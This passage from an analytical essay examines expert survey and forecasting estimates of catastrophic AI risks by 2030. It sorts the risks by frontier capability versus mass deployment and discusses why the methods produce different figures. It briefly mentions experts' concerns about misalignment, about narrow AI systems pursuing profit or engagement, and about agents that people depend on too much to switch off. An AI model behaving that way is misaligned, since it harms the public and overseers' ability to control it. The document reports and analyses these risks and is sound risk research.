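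Experts expected mitigations to reduce some risks more than others. With mitigations, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, their estimates for dangerous capabilities and misalignment by a little under half, and their estimate for environmental harm by less than a third. This left the estimate for dangerous capabilities only about one percentage point above the one for inequality and unemployment. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

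### Sorting the risks by strategy

The experts did not say which national strategy causes each risk. A rough way to sort the risks is to ask which would fall most if a given strategy stopped.

| Main driver | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrated frontier capability | Dangerous capabilities, misalignment, competitive dynamics |
| Pervasive deployment | False information, loss of a shared reality, fraud, overreliance, loss of human agency, inequality and unemployment, devaluation of human effort, discrimination, unequal performance across groups, toxic content, loss of privacy, unreliable systems |
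| Either | Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, governance failure, disinformation and surveillance, multi-agent risks, security flaws in AI systems, lack of transparency |

This leaves out the welfare of AI systems, because the severity scale had no way to record harm to them.

The estimates for all three frontier risks were above 16%, compared with 12.8% for false information, the deployment risk with the highest average severity. That gives some support to people who worry more about the frontier, but several of the highest estimates are for risks that could come from either strategy.

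The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal's use of a tool anyone can download. Power could become centralized because a few companies own the best models, or because a government puts cheap surveillance software in every city. Environmental harm comes largely from data centres, which use electricity both to train frontier models and to answer everyday requests. Thirty-four experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

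Multi-agent risks are just as hard to assign to either deployment or frontier capability. One expert worried that people would lose track of millions of agents but depend on them too much to switch them off. Another was more concerned about networks of agents than about a single AGI, but only once AI had reached AGI level. The first risk could arise from deployment alone, while the second also requires frontier capability.

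The frontier risk categories include some harms from modest AI. Under dangerous capabilities, one expert counted extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, and another warned about specialised biology models. An expert who rated misalignment expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to do more damage by 2030 than one superintelligence. The definition of competitive dynamics covers rushing to deploy AI as well as to develop it. If those cases influenced the ratings, the estimates overstate how much of the danger is specific to the frontier.

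Of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, one comes mainly from frontier capability (dangerous capabilities), one comes mainly from deployment (inequality and unemployment), and three could come from either. A government that abandoned one of the two strategies could therefore still face most of these risks.

Adding up the estimates for each strategy would be misleading. There are four times as many deployment risks as frontier risks, partly because of how finely the researchers divided everyday harms. The categories also overlap, since AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that nobody should combine the probabilities into one figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe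 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 were different names for the same event.

The estimates are also for a world in which countries pursue both strategies at once. We can't infer from an 18% chance of catastrophic power centralization how much of that risk would disappear if the United States stopped at modest systems or China slowed AI Plus. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world may still be at risk from countries that don't. To compare the strategies directly, researchers would have to ask experts about other scenarios, such as one where frontier development stopped but deployment continued.

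### Why overreliance worries experts more than its severity suggests

Each expert could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Their choices varied widely. The most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of lists, followed by power centralization on 23.5% and disinformation and influence on 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities tied with loss of a shared reality at 21.6%. Overreliance was the eighth most common choice, although it ranked only 20th by severity.

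This may be partly because different people answered the two questions. Only experts who knew about overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk may stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts worry about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale makes the second explanation plausible. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy, but has no category for lost skills, weaker friendships or emotional dependence. One expert's example of overreliance was lawyers who submitted court documents with material that AI had invented. A single case could easily cost $10,000, which is the threshold for a "minor" loss on the financial scale. Many such cases could seriously damage a legal system before anyone could estimate the financial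 loss.

The five-year limit also makes slow harms look less severe. An expert who chose overreliance wrote that it "evolves silently" and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions adopt it. Another chose loss of human agency because the next five years might offer the only good chance to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dependence on AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2050. A survey that stopped at 2030 would rank it below a risk whose probability reached 5% by 2030 and never rose further. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk could therefore be serious and still get a low score.

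Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period so that experts could base their answers on visible trends. That period is reasonable for a survey meant to guide current decisions, but it is less suitable for comparing strategies whose effects arrive at different speeds.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were. They gave the highest ratings to information, finance and national security, and lower ones to sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and manufacturing. AI Plus would put much more AI into farms and factories, so it might make those sectors more vulnerable. The ratings don't establish that, because the sectors also differ in other ways, such as how quickly a failure spreads.

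Experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They did so even for many harms that happen during everyday use. One expert compared AI with social media, where users share false information but platforms are the best place to intervene.

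Another expert disagreed, arguing that solar cell makers aren't responsible for coal miners' jobs, and that call centres, rather than chatbot developers, should look after the workers that chatbots replace. On that view, regulating a few frontier developers would do little about inequality, which depends more on what employers and governments do.

### Much lower estimates from a forecasting tournament

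A forecasting tournament produced far lower probabilities. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over short periods. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other participants' forecasts. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

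The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the top of that range, but the two figures describe different events. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and didn't count financial losses. Someone could give a 20% chance to a $100 billion cyberattack and a 0.1% chance to 800 million deaths without contradiction. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% isn't directly comparable with either figure because it concerns an existential catastrophe by 2070.

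Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with forecasting platforms, where the public predicts events, and find them consistent "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since a 20% estimate would count as consistent with a 2% forecast. The question they cite from the platform Metaculus is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is far fewer deaths than the Delphi study requires but twice the financial loss.

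Some of the gap may still be real disagreement. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Specialists may know more about the technology, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its risks. Superforecasters may be less prone to that bias, but there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to new technologies or distant events.

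The Delphi experts were not a random sample. Some nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people known to have been invited completed the survey. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America and only 17 were from Asia, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese experts see the risks of China's strategy.

The tournament also suggests that a 2030 deadline misses frontier risk as well as slow harms. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. That is more than eight times the highest estimate for 2030, even though extinction is much worse than 800 million deaths. If forecasters expect the most dangerous AI to arrive after 2030, a survey that looks only five years ahead will miss most of its risk.

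Both sets of estimates are also out of date. Tournament participants made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Delphi experts finished before Claude Mythos Preview, the Wuhan robotaxi breakdown and the attack on Hugging Face, which all came in 2026. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating such surveys as AI improves. New surveys would show whether events like these make experts more worried about frontier models, mass deployment or both.
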